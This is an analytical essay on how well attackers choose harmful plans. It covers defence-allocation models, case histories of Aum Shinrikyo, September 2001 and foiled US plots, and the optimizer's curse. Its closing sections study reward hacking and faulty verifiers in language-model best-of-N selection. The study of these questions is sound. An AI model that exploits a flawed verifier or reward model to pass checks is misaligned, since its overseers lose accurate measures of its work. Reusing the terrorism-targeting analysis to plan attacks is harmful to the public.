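Now suppose the attacker can find out whether B will work before he commits. B has a 60% chance of working, and if it will, he uses it and succeeds. Otherwise he uses A, which still has a 30% chance.

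- Guarding only B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, as before. It does nothing when he turns to A.
- Guarding both lightly saves 0.6 × 800,000 when he uses B and 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 when he turns to A, which makes 576,000.

The better defence has changed, although the defender has learned nothing new about either plan. In the next table, the attacker can research both plans and, as Brown and Cox assume, uses A if both would work.

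| What the attacker learns before choosing | Expected deaths if the defender guards only B | Expected deaths if the defender guards both lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend a robust defence when the defender doesn't know what the attacker will learn. The defender lists the attack probabilities consistent with what they know, works out the worst expected loss for each defence, and chooses the defence with the lowest one. Here that is the light defence of both plans, whose worst expected loss is 144,000 deaths, compared with 342,000. If the attacker turns out to know nothing, this choice results in an extra 60,000 expected deaths.

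A defender who prefers ordinary probabilities can reach the same decision by putting a probability on what the attacker will learn. If he will either learn nothing or learn about B, guarding both is better when the probability that he learns about B is above 62.5%. If he will either learn nothing or learn about both plans, the threshold falls to about 23%. So the example is a strong argument against fixed probabilities of attack, but it doesn't refute the principle that Ezell and colleagues defended. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model an attacker's future information with decision trees or game trees, but they object that the standard method leaves it out.

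A later paper, *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance*, describes adversarial risk analysis as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis that doesn't assume common knowledge. Standard game theory usually assumes that each side knows the other's options and aims, and knows that the other side knows them too. That assumption is implausible for a government and a secret group.

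Brown and Cox also say that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans thoroughly, because only then might there be no attack, but without any defences this research raises the expected toll from 600,000 to 720,000. There is a 28% chance (0.7 × 0.4) that neither plan would work, in which case the informed attacker stays at home, so the chance of an attack falls from 1 to 0.72. But every attack he does make succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack is also 0.72, up from 0.60 for an attacker who knows nothing.

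The remark is therefore true of the number of attacks but false of deaths. It could also be true of total damage if failed attacks do other harm, for example by causing panic. In this example, the ignorant attacker does more damage on average than the fully informed one only if a failed attack does more than 30% as much harm as a successful one. Accurate information can't reduce the chance of success for an attacker who uses it properly and wants only to succeed, since he could always ignore it. But it can for an attacker who also dislikes wasted effort, because he may give up a plan that still had a one in ten chance of working. This gives some support to Brown and Cox's suggestion that defenders should reveal credible information about their countermeasures.

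### Concentrating or spreading the defences

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) studies how to divide a limited budget among several sites when each extra unit of money reduces the damage at a site by a fixed amount. The best policy against chance is to concentrate the money where it has the most effect, while the best policy against an opponent who chooses where to strike is to spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site or sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing money in proportion to risk.

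Suppose an incident would kill 1,000 people at site A or 900 at site B. The defender has ten units of money, and each unit saves 100 people if spent at A or 80 if spent at B. If a natural disaster is equally likely at either site, a unit saves 50 lives on average at A and 40 at B, so the defender should spend all ten at A.

| Division of the ten units | Deaths if A is hit | Deaths if B is hit | Average if chance picks the site | Deaths if an attacker picks the worse site |
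|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at A | 0 | 900 | 450 | 900 |
| Five at each | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| In proportion to undefended deaths (5.3 and 4.7) | 474 | 521 | 497 | 521 |

An attacker who sees that the defender has spent everything on A goes to B and kills 900 people, only 100 fewer than he could have killed if the defender had spent nothing. The best defence against him is five units at each site, because moving money away from either site would raise the deaths there above 500. The proportional division does worse than concentrating the money when the risk is chance, and worse than an even split when it is an attacker, though in this example it does quite well against both.

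A defender who spreads the defences may still leave some sites unprotected. If an attack on a third site would kill 400 people, the defender should spend nothing on it, since the attacker can already kill 500 elsewhere.

The National Academies committee argued that a defence planned against an attacker who maximises deaths is also safe if he wants something else. It is safe in the sense that no attacker can kill more than 500 people once the defender has put five units at each site. But it may be far from the best defence against the actual attacker. If he cares only about A, because it is a famous building, putting all ten units there would save everybody, whereas the even split leaves 500 people dead.

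Defenders are often unsure which targets an attacker values most. According to Zhuang and Bier, earlier work found that this uncertainty leads the defender to hedge somewhat but doesn't radically change the game or its solution. A government should use good evidence about a group's aims, but a plan that depends entirely on thin evidence is risky.

### When is a random model good enough?

In the two-site example, an attacker who has no idea which site is weaker picks it about half the time, and the random model is correct. But a slight ability to find the weaker site is enough to make spreading the better policy. If the defender puts everything at A, the expected toll is 900 times the chance that the attacker picks B, which exceeds the even split's toll of 500 once that chance is above about 56%.

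The threshold depends on how much protection the defender gives up by spreading. If each unit spent at B saved only 20 people, the best defence against an attacker who always chose the deadlier site would put 2.5 units at A and 7.5 at B, and an attack on either site would kill 750 people. Concentrating everything at A would then be better unless the attacker picked B more than 83% of the time. DHS was right that attackers' ignorance matters, but the best defence depends on how ignorant they are and how much protection is lost by spreading. Neither side of the dispute settled the empirical question of how well real attackers choose.

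Fixed probabilities are also adequate when nothing the attacker could learn would change his choice. Brown and Cox give a version of their example in which research would show that B's chance is either 40% or 80%, and that A's is either 25% or 35%. The attacker chooses B in every case, so the defender should guard B, which is also the simple model's result. Fixed probabilities are adequate, too, when the attacker is committed to a single target and would give up if he couldn't attack it.

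We can often predict what a large number of attackers will do in total without understanding any one of them. An insurer can price burglary cover from last year's claims, even though each burglar chose which house to rob. The prediction may fail if defences change much, for example if half the street installs alarms and the burglars move to the other half. Catastrophic attacks are much harder to predict, because there are few to learn from and a single one can lead governments to change their defences.

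Some defences are good under either model because they work against many kinds of attack. Washburn noted that an action might help against every contagious disease and still look unattractive in the DHS ranking, since most of these diseases individually ranked low. Brown and Cox likewise want governments to spend less effort guessing where attacks are likely and more on making infrastructure resilient. Suppose the defender in the two-site example could buy enough hospital capacity to halve the deaths at either site, for the same price as the ten units. An incident would then kill 500 people at A or 450 at B. This is as good as the even split against an attacker who picks the worse site. Against chance, it averages 475 deaths, only 25 more than putting everything at A.

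## Why have most mass-casualty attackers done far less harm than they could have?

The dispute over the DHS assessment did not settle how well real attackers choose among their options. Most people who have set out to kill on a large scale have killed few people or nobody, and bad choices are only one possible reason. They may also have wanted something other than deaths, lacked skills, money or equipment, or been stopped by the police. Telling these reasons apart requires knowing what the attackers considered, tested and rejected, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is one of the few cases documented in that much detail.

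### Aum Shinrikyo

Few groups have come closer than Aum Shinrikyo to having mass death as their objective. Shoko Asahara founded it as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it had about 4,000 members by 1989, and by 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties there, and offices in three other countries. In 1990 it spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. The defeat seems to have changed Asahara's aim from surviving the apocalypse he had predicted to causing it.

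Much of what outsiders know about the cult's biological weapons programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a report based on interviews and letters with the cult's former leaders. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the project, and Bleek worked on its early stages. Japanese investigators had apparently never questioned members about the programme in detail, since it hadn't hurt anyone.

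The programme began when Asahara asked his followers what the most potent poison was. One of them named a toxin, and after the election Asahara ordered the cult to acquire it. His question ranked poisons by strength, when what mattered was how many people this particular group could kill with them.

The product had no effect on mice in the cult's own tests, and a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned showed no sign of illness. The cult released large amounts anyway in 1990, at about half a dozen places. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the authorities didn't notice.

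Later that year the police arrested three leaders for land fraud. The cult took this as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities. It began again in 1992 with a different biological agent, apparently on Asahara's whim, and in 1993 started mass production without evidence that the material could make anyone ill. When releases of that agent failed too, the cult went back to the first toxin and failed again. Bleek's account includes about ten biological releases, with no known human casualties.

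The cult had also been working on chemical weapons, which eventually replaced the biological ones. Its attempts to assassinate individuals with several chemical agents failed, but it killed people more than once with the nerve agent sarin. The largest attack, on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500 (Zanders, 2016, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*). By then the cult had spent about five years and millions of dollars on unconventional weapons.

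Aum considered many options. Members looked into plasma guns and giant mirrors in space, and several travelled to Serbia to read Nikola Tesla's papers on earthquake machines. The cult also bought land in Australia, hoping to mine uranium. But it did little to find out which of these ideas would work. Asahara chose the projects, so having many members didn't protect the group from his errors of judgment.

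The cult did learn slowly from its failures, and eventually moved from weapons that had killed nobody to one that killed people. Asahara explained the failures by claiming that the US government had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time. He blamed the weapon, but much of the trouble was in how his followers worked.

It is unclear whether a better search would have led to more deaths. Bleek thinks the biological programme failed for several reasons, and that if the cult had solved one problem, others would probably have stopped it. He stresses tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and can't get from written instructions. The head of the programme had studied veterinary medicine and virology but had no such experience with bacteria. The cult's search mistake was to keep treating a plan it couldn't carry out as an option.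 This mistake is hard to separate from its lack of skill, because people without the skill are also less able to recognize that they lack it.

According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several American public figures predicted after the subway attack that terrorists would cause mass casualties with unconventional weapons within five or ten years. Ten years passed without such an event. The forecasters were right that some groups wanted one, but Aum's record was already a reason to doubt that motive and money would be enough. Bleek more cautiously concludes that a later group might make fewer mistakes.

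### Fifty plots against the United States

Most plotters have far fewer resources than Aum had. In *The Terrorism Delusion*, Mueller and Stewart collected the 50 known cases of Islamist extremists targeting the United States in the decade after September 2001 and sorted them by how far each one got.

| Kind of case | Cases | People killed |
|---|---|---|
| A conspiracy or connection that might have become a plot | 3 | 0 |
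| A plot that the authorities disrupted | 16 | 0 |
| A plot that police operatives or informants largely created or helped along | 24 | 0 |
| An attack or attempted attack | 7 | 16 |

Gunmen in three of the seven attacks caused all 16 deaths, 13 of them in a single shooting. No terrorist in that period managed to set off even a primitive bomb in the country. The Boston Marathon bombers did so later, in 2013, but they had no money and apparently no escape plan. In *Hapless, disorganized and irrational*, Mueller and Stewart say this failure to think about the aftermath was typical of the earlier cases too.

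The attackers in these cases showed little sign of comparing targets. Mueller and Stewart describe the choice as often "effectively a random process". One man picked a place because it was nearby. A group in Los Angeles listed places within 20 miles of its members' apartment, some of which didn't exist. In Norway, a neo-Nazi on his way to bomb one building took a tram in the wrong direction and bombed another. If these cases are typical, the DHS model's random attacker was a closer match for such people than its critics allowed, though the real attackers chose at random only among a few nearby targets.

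For *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy*, Kenney (2008) interviewed 88 people in Britain and Spain, including officials, journalists and Islamic activists, and concluded that militants learn, but not particularly well. They change phones, code words and safe houses when they think the police are listening, and sometimes move to an easier target, but they rarely rethink their strategy. One American official told him that militants start with a plan and then build the skills around it. A searcher would do nearly the reverse, looking at what it can do before choosing what to attempt.

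Kenney offers several reasons for the poor learning.

- Anyone who practises for an attack risks being seen, so police pressure keeps plotters inexperienced.
- Suicide attackers take what they have learned with them. The Provisional IRA, by contrast, improved over a campaign that lasted decades.
- Fighting in a foreign war teaches skills that are of limited use for working secretly in a Western city.
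- Some militants believe that God has already decided the outcome. A former leader of one British group told Kenney that this left little need for precautions.

Much of Kenney's evidence is about secrecy, however, and a group can be careless about secrecy and still choose a deadly plan. Before the 2004 Madrid train bombings, a police officer stopped one of the organizers for speeding, in a stolen car with false plates, on the way back from collecting explosives. The group also used telephone cards that the police could trace, and the police surrounded several of the bombers about three weeks after the attack. These mistakes prevented further bombings that the group had planned, but not the first attack, which killed more than 190 people. Such carelessness limits how many attacks a group can attempt, but it is weaker evidence of how well the group chose its first one.

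### September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people and took years to plan. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed first proposed a version to Osama bin Laden in 1996. Bin Laden gave it al-Qaida's full support in early 1999, and that spring the two met with another leader to draw up a first list of targets, according to the text reprinted in the *9/11 Commission Report*. Of all the attacks on record, this one seems the most likely to have resulted from a thorough search.

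There are signs that al-Qaida searched through different options for attacks. Its camps encouraged trainees to "think creatively" about mass murder, the Lawrence Journal-World reported in *9-11 commission says plot initially involved 10 planes*. Al-Qaida also dropped Mohammed's original ten-plane plan as unfeasible after a lukewarm response from bin Laden, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Al Qaeda Had 10-Plane Plot for U.S., Report Says*. This suggests that its leaders took the risk of failure into account.

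The plotters also corrected their mistakes. Two of the men they first sent to train as pilots had fought in Bosnia, but one barely spoke English and the other spoke none. Al-Qaida replaced them as pilots with men who had lived in the West for years. Kenney credits much of the plot's success to such corrections.

Other facts fit less well with the idea that the planners searched for the most harmful plan. According to American RadioWorks' *New Details of the al Qaeda Plot*, Mohammed originally planned to land the tenth plane himself and give a speech denouncing US policy. He called this the centrepiece, and a planner who ranked plans only by deaths would hardly have built one around a speech. This is his own account, and the commission's staff could confirm only parts of it. The date was uncertain until weeks before the attacks, and the hijackers' leader may still not have chosen one plane's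 target two days before, as OODA Loop (2004) reported. One of the pilots nearly dropped out.

These accounts describe five years spent on one idea. The planners changed its size, targets and crew, but nothing in the accounts shows that al-Qaida compared it with a wide range of other plans by how many people each would kill. Al-Qaida seems to have refined a single plan rather than chosen the best of many.

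Mueller and Stewart think the September 11 attacks succeeded largely because of luck, and they argue this partly from Khalid Sheikh Mohammed's record. He claimed a part in well over a dozen other plots, and all of them failed or never came close to happening except the 2002 Bali bombings, to which he may only have contributed money. Some of these claims are probably boasts. But suppose he started twelve ambitious plots, each with an independent 10% chance of success. The chance of at least one success would be 72%, even if he had no skill at choosing between plots. Persistence alone could therefore produce one enormous success among many failures.

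The death toll of the September 2001 attacks also gives no reason to think that the planners did as much harm as they could have. Brookings' *Countering Terrorism* (2016) reports that the Global Terrorism Database lists nearly 157,000 attacks since 1970, and the deadliest of so many would be exceptional even if no attacker had ever compared two plans. The most reasonable reading is that the planners had a strong idea, improved it with unusual patience and had a good deal of luck, so the attacks show what a moderately good search can do.

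### Rival explanations

Weak search and its rivals predict different things, at least when we consider them one at a time.

| Main reason for low tolls | What we should then find |
|---|---|
| Weak search | Plotters overlook deadlier plans that they would have wanted and could have carried out |
| Other aims | Plotters knowingly reject deadlier plans and are satisfied with attacks that kill few |
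| Few capable recruits | One skilled newcomer makes a group far more dangerous |
| Interruption | Plots are workable and well advanced when the police step in |
| Lack of means | Larger and richer groups carry out deadlier attacks |

**Other aims.** Groups in many countries have put months or years into elaborate attacks that killed few people. Incompetence might explain any one of these failures, but the number of them suggests that the groups may be after something else, such as attention. Mueller and Stewart count hundreds of terrorist incidents in the United States in the 1970s, most of them bombings, and 72 deaths. The bombers could clearly build bombs that worked, so technical failure is a poor explanation for the low death toll. In the later cases, 14 of the 16 deaths occurred at military bases and recruitment centres, which fits the attackers' anger at American foreign policy better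 than a wish to kill as many people as possible.

But the argument needs evidence from before the attack of what the attackers wanted, because aims inferred afterward can be chosen to fit the result. It also doesn't easily explain Aum, whose leader wanted an apocalypse. Many of the plotters in the American cases could not explain how killing a few random people would help their cause. If they were really pursuing political change, they were also bad at finding ways to achieve it. Mueller and Stewart make the same point about bin Laden, whose greatest success provoked an invasion of his base in Afghanistan and turned much of the Muslim world against him.

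**Few recruits are capable.** According to the writer Shikha Dalmia, whom Mueller and Stewart quote, an attacker in the West must be radical enough to die, Westernized enough to pass unnoticed, ingenious, meticulous, self-sufficient, disciplined and psychologically tough. If 30% of recruits had each of these seven traits, and the traits were independent, only about one recruit in 4,600 would have all seven. In practice, these traits tend to occur together, so the true share is probably higher, but a movement could still have many members and hardly any able attackers.

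The 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center is the best evidence that skilled people matter. The FBI had judged the group too inept to pose much of a threat. Then, according to RANE's *Stray Mutts Can Still Bite* (2016), an experienced terrorist named Ramzi Yousef arrived in New York and used the same men to build and set off a huge bomb. His arrival improved the group's abilities, presumably without changing its aims much. General intelligence seems a poor substitute for such experience. Medical doctors carried out the failed 2007 car-bomb attacks in London and Glasgow, and Kenney describes their work as amateurish.

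**Interruption.** The police have stopped many plots. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, studied 176 plots against American targets over 25 years that failed or were foiled. He found that ordinary police work and domestic intelligence collection stopped most of them, with less help from clever analysis than people tend to assume. Carafano, Zuckerman and McNeill (2011), in *39 Terror Plots Foiled Since 9/11*, cover much the same American cases as Mueller and Stewart, but present them as successes of intelligence work and information sharing.

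The two sides agree that the authorities disrupted these plots, but disagree about what the plots would otherwise have done, which nobody observed. The seven cases that reached the attack stage killed an average of 2.3 people each. At that rate, the 16 disrupted plots would have killed about 37. This estimate assumes that the two groups were alike, but one of the 16 was a plan to blow up several airliners over the Atlantic in 2006. Kenney thinks it might have rivalled September 2001 in tactical sophistication if it had succeeded. A single attack of that size would kill more people than all the others together, so even if nearly all the plotters were hopeless, it doesn't follow that the police saved few lives.

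The risk of being caught also makes attackers worse at searching for a good plan. A Spanish counter-terrorism official told Kenney that plotters no longer spend long planning, because the longer they take, the more likely someone is to notice them. Plotters also discuss their plans less, because leaders who fear discovery tell each member only what he needs to know. Some of the apparent stupidity in these cases is therefore an effect of policing, and might diminish if plotters could plan in safety.

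**Lack of means.** An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes a study of nearly 400 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2008, which found that larger and more experienced groups attacked more often, but their individual attacks were no deadlier. This finding and Aum's history both count against a simple version of the view that attackers kill few because they lack people and money. Files on a computer seized in Afghanistan in 2001 also suggest that al-Qaida budgeted only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on unconventional weapons, so a group can lack means because it chose to spend little on them.

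Attackers' resources still matter in the deadliest attacks. Mueller and Stewart wrote in 2012 that no terrorist attack other than September 11 had killed more than a few hundred people. The October 2023 attack on Israel killed about 1,200, and Hamas, which led it, governed a territory and had thousands of armed men.

The same study provides only limited evidence for weak search as an explanation. The toll per attack didn't rise as groups gained experience, which suggests they weren't learning to choose deadlier plans. But we would see the same result if they weren't trying to raise the toll, or if defenders improved at the same pace.

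We could distinguish these explanations better with records of what plotters discussed than with death tolls. If plotters never thought of a deadlier plan, their search was narrow. If they thought of one but dropped it because it would disgust their supporters, they were limited by their aims. If they dropped it because nobody could carry it out, they lacked skill or means. Aum's former leaders have given roughly this kind of account, which suggests both a weak search and missing skills. We know that al-Qaida rejected one larger plan for September 2001 as unfeasible. We know much less about most of the 50 American cases, and in the 24 that informants or police operatives shaped, it is often unclear what the plotters would have considered without them. These cases are good evidence that the plotters were incapable, but weaker evidence about what they would have chosen if they had been able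 to carry out more.

### The plots that nobody recorded

All of this evidence comes from plots that somebody noticed and wrote about, and inept plotters are easier to notice. Suppose there are 100 plots, 80 inept and 20 competent, and the police stop 75% of the inept ones and 25% of the competent ones. They stop 65 plots, 60 inept and 5 competent. Anyone who studied only the foiled plots would conclude that about 8% of plots are competent, when the true share is 20%.

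Kenney tried to reduce this bias by including attacks that succeeded, such as those in Madrid and London, and found basic errors in those too. *American jihadi terrorism*, by Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues, also compares fatal attacks with unsuccessful plots. Police operatives make the bias worse in the American cases, because a man whom a stranger can talk into a plot is probably more gullible than most.

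In the example, though, 15 competent plots that the police miss go ahead, and people would notice the results. Mueller and Stewart use this argument against the claim that many able terrorists remain undiscovered. They ask why so many able terrorists would have done so little, especially in the months after September 2001, before the new security measures were in place.

They are equally sceptical about plots that officials say they foiled in secret. When the journalist Dana Priest asked intelligence officials for examples, even in general terms, she received none. Police forces usually publicize their successes, and the large leak of classified documents in 2010 contained little that was new. It is therefore unlikely that many catastrophes were foiled in secret, though a few may have been.

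People who faced lesser charges are less visible. By one FBI estimate, only one terrorism case in four leads to terrorism charges, and in others prosecutors use a simpler charge, such as an immigration offence. Mueller and Stewart think these plots were even less likely than the known ones to lead to serious violence. That may be true of most of them, but prosecutors can also lack evidence for a terrorism charge because a plotter was careful.

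Abandoned plots are even harder to count. One man among the 50 cases looked into destroying a bridge for al-Qaida and decided it was too difficult, but we know about him only because the authorities caught him. Someone who compared several plans, judged them all too likely to fail and went back to ordinary life would leave no trace, yet would have searched better than most people in the record. Leaving such people out makes would-be attackers look worse at choosing than they are as a group, though these people add nothing to the death toll.

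Attacks that fail completely can also go unrecorded, which makes the average recorded attack deadlier than the average attempt. The authorities did not notice Aum's releases in 1990. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings, and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. If the cult had broken up in 1994, its biological programme might still be unknown.

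## What happens when the searcher misjudges its options or cannot carry them out?

Aum Shinrikyo's leaders misjudged their biological agents, believing they were deadly when they weren't. Their followers also failed in execution, because they lacked the skill to make deadlier ones. Either failure can happen without the other. A burglar may choose an empty safe and open it perfectly, or choose the right safe and fail to open it. Comparing more options gives a searcher more chances to be misled by a wrong estimate, but it doesn't change how well the searcher can carry one out.

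### The option that looks best

Suppose a planner compares three plans, each with a true value of zero. Its estimate of each plan's value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, so it overestimates the value of its chosen plan by 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

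The curse is weaker when the plans differ in true value. If their true values are one unit apart, the planner picks the best plan 73% of the time and overestimates the value of its pick by 0.54 on average. If they are three units apart, it picks the best plan 98% of the time and overestimates by only 0.07 on average. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the 0.54 figure, replacing an earlier 0.22 that resulted from a simulation error.

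For anyone worried about harm, what the chosen plan actually does matters more than the planner's disappointment. The plan's actual effect is easy to calculate when the options' true values and the errors in estimating them follow bell curves. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate is the true value plus an independent error with a standard deviation of e.

1. The estimates have a standard deviation of √(1 + e²). The highest of n estimates therefore averages m√(1 + e²), where m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve.
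2. Real differences between the options account for 1/(1 + e²) of the variance in the estimates. Options with an estimate of S are therefore worth S/(1 + e²) on average.
3. Putting these together, the chosen option is worth m/√(1 + e²) on average.

The correlation between estimates and true values is also 1/√(1 + e²), so the chosen option is worth the expected maximum, m, times this correlation. For n = 1,000, m is 3.24.

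| Size of the errors (e) | Correlation | Estimated value of the chosen option | Its true value | Options that a perfect judge would need for the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 4.58 | 2.29 | about 56 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 10.25 | 1.02 | about 4 |

With the largest errors, the chosen option looks ten times as good as it is. It is still better than a typical draw, and with errors of this kind, comparing more options never makes the choice worse on average. But searching more is an inefficient way to make up for misjudgement. A searcher whose errors are as large as the spread of true values would need to compare about 250,000 options to reach 3.24. With errors three times as large, it would need about a trillion trillion.

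A searcher that knows how large its errors are can avoid disappointment by shrinking each estimate towards the average. Smith and Winkler did this with a statistical method called hierarchical Bayesian analysis, and so did an independent paper a year later, according to its co-author's blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). If the errors are equally large for every option, shrinking the estimates doesn't change the ranking, so the searcher picks the same option and does just as much harm, though the result surprises it less.

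Shrinking estimates changes the choice when some options are harder to judge than others. Suppose an attacker has 100 familiar plans, which he can judge perfectly, and 100 novel ones, which he judges with errors three times the spread of true values. The true values have the same average and spread in both groups. If he takes his estimates at face value, he will almost always choose a novel plan, worth 0.79 on average. If he shrinks them, he will usually choose the best familiar plan and average at least 2.51. An attacker who doesn't know the limits of his knowledge tends to choose the plans he understands least, which may be part of why Aum's members looked into earthquake machines.

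### When the errors have heavy tails

An estimate can be extremely high because the option is extremely good or because the error is extremely large. A searcher that accepts only options with extremely high estimates gets whichever case is more common among them. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyse a searcher that picks at random from the options whose estimates exceed some threshold. They prove two results about what happens as the threshold rises without limit, both assuming that the errors are independent of the true values.

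- **No gain.** The chosen option's average true value falls back to the average of all options. This happens if the errors have a heavy tail (in the sense that when two errors have a huge sum, one of them is nearly always huge by itself) and the true values have a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail than the errors.
- **Unlimited gain.** The chosen option's average true value grows without limit. This happens if the tail of the errors shrinks faster than any exponential, as a bell curve does, and the true values have a finite mean but no upper limit.

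For example, suppose the true values follow a standard bell curve and the errors follow the Pareto distribution with a = 2. The best-looking of 100 options is then about 0.3 standard deviations better than average, but the best-looking of a million is only about 0.003 better, because the larger search mostly finds options with larger errors.

Errors with an exponential tail fit neither result. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covers this case for a searcher that takes the best-looking of n options whose true values have an upper and a lower limit. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true value of the chosen option keeps improving towards the best possible value as n grows. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, it levels off between the average and the best. If they are heavy-tailed, it eventually returns to the average.

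Even errors that follow a bell curve can ruin a search if they are largest for the worst options. Gui and colleagues prove that hard selection can then do worse than picking at random, because the worst options produce most of the extreme estimates. An attacker considering exotic weapons could plausibly face this problem. A plan based on false physics has a true toll of zero, but somebody who believes in it might predict a toll of any size.

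However, heavy tails protect the searcher when they are in the harm and not in the errors, because the deadliest plans are then so far ahead of the rest that moderate errors seldom hide them. Suppose deaths per plan follow a Pareto distribution with a = 2, and the attacker's estimate is the true toll times a random log-normal factor that falls between one-half and two about two-thirds of the time. The plan that looks deadliest out of a million then kills about 1,390 people on average, compared with 1,770 for the plan that really is deadliest. The attacker typically overestimates the toll of his chosen plan by a factor of about 2.6 but gives up only 21% of the harm, and this percentage hardly changes if he searches longer.

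The calculation assumes that errors of a factor of 1,000 practically never happen. That may be reasonable for variations on a familiar attack, but Aum's planners expected mass death from material that harmed nobody.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in reward models, which are programs trained to score a language model's answers. The scores they sampled from two such models appeared mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. But they acknowledge that errors and true values don't seem to be independent in practice, so neither result applies exactly.

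### Choosing with a faulty verifier

In AI experiments, the searcher's estimates come from a verifier, such as a set of software tests, a reward model, or another language model acting as a judge. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied verifiers that sometimes accept wrong answers. For each problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, they had language models write programs until one passed the standard tests. They then ran a much larger set of tests on that program.

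Some programs passed the standard tests but failed the larger set. More attempts don't make a passing program more likely to be right, so they can't raise the share of correct programs above a certain limit. Problems that take many attempts also tend to be hard, and on hard problems a passing program is more likely to be wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized each wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten and sometimes zero. The models they used are now old, but the reason for the limit applies to any model.

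In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives the exact cap for a searcher that submits a random accepted answer. Suppose 10% of a model's answers to a question are right, and the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Of every 1,000 answers, it accepts 95 right ones and 45 wrong ones. The submitted answer is therefore right at most 68% of the time, however many answers the model produces. If only 1% of the model's answers are right, the cap falls to 16%.

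A searcher can produce right answers far more often than it can recognise them. In data that Iyengar reanalysed, a small Llama model given thousands of attempts produced at least one right answer to 98% of a set of mathematics problems, but its most common answer was right for only about 43%. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer, grows roughly as a power law with the number of attempts, but this growth is of limited use to a searcher that can't tell which attempt succeeded.

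A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are harder to catch. Iyengar found that 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, passed HumanEval's standard tests, compared with 31% of the wrong programs by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that passing programs are less often wrong when a stronger model wrote them. Both findings can hold because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs to begin with. For example, suppose every correct program passes. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass, 31% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, only 3% of its passing programs are wrong.

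Verifiers have improved since 2024. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a method that combines many imperfect judges and reward models and gives more weight to those that seem more accurate. With Weaver, the open model Llama 3.3 70B averaged 87.7% across several sets of reasoning and mathematics questions.

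Such gains don't carry over to every subject. When Iyengar used Weaver's scores to pick answers from another Llama model, 86% to 93% of the chosen answers were right on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, about 43% were right, compared with 46% to 49% when using a single call to one randomly chosen judge.

Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges. Using the majority vote of nine calls instead of a single call changed the success rate there by no more than 0.3 percentage points. On GPQA, the same change added 4.8 points when there were 64 answers to choose from.

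### How many candidates are too many?

On a given task, the performance of a searcher that submits any accepted answer can level off but not fall as it compares more candidates, while one that always submits the highest-scoring answer may get worse. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that a larger search selects answers less like those the reward model learned from, and that these can score well for reasons unrelated to quality.

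*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point beyond which more optimization lowers true quality. It gives a method for finding this threshold from a sample of answers whose true quality is known. It also states that true quality has at most one turning point as the number of candidates grows, which would mean that once true quality starts to fall, adding more candidates never raises it again.

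This claim is too strong. Suppose a verifier ranks all possible answers, and the right ones are those between the top 10% and the top 1%, plus those in the top 0.01%. The top-ranked of n random answers is then right 9% of the time for n = 1, 71% for n = 25, 6% for n = 500, and almost always for n = 100,000. Gui and colleagues prove a more limited result: as n grows, the average quality of the chosen answer can't switch between rising and falling more times than true quality does as rank rises. So a searcher that does worse after comparing 500 options than after 25 might still succeed with a much larger search.

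Small searches seem to make results worse only rarely. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a reward model and a type of task, with 32 answers to each question. In six of them, all involving programming, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. One reward model did best with two candidates, and its accuracy was 5.9 points lower with 32. For three others, selecting among any number of candidates did worse than taking a single random answer.

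*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated robot arm. The arm's controller proposed up to 75 movements at a time, and a physics simulation picked the best. Khattar and colleagues deliberately put errors into some of these simulations.

| 60 tasks | One candidate | 75 candidates, faulty verifier | 75 candidates, perfect verifier |
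|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Runs that broke a safety rule | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

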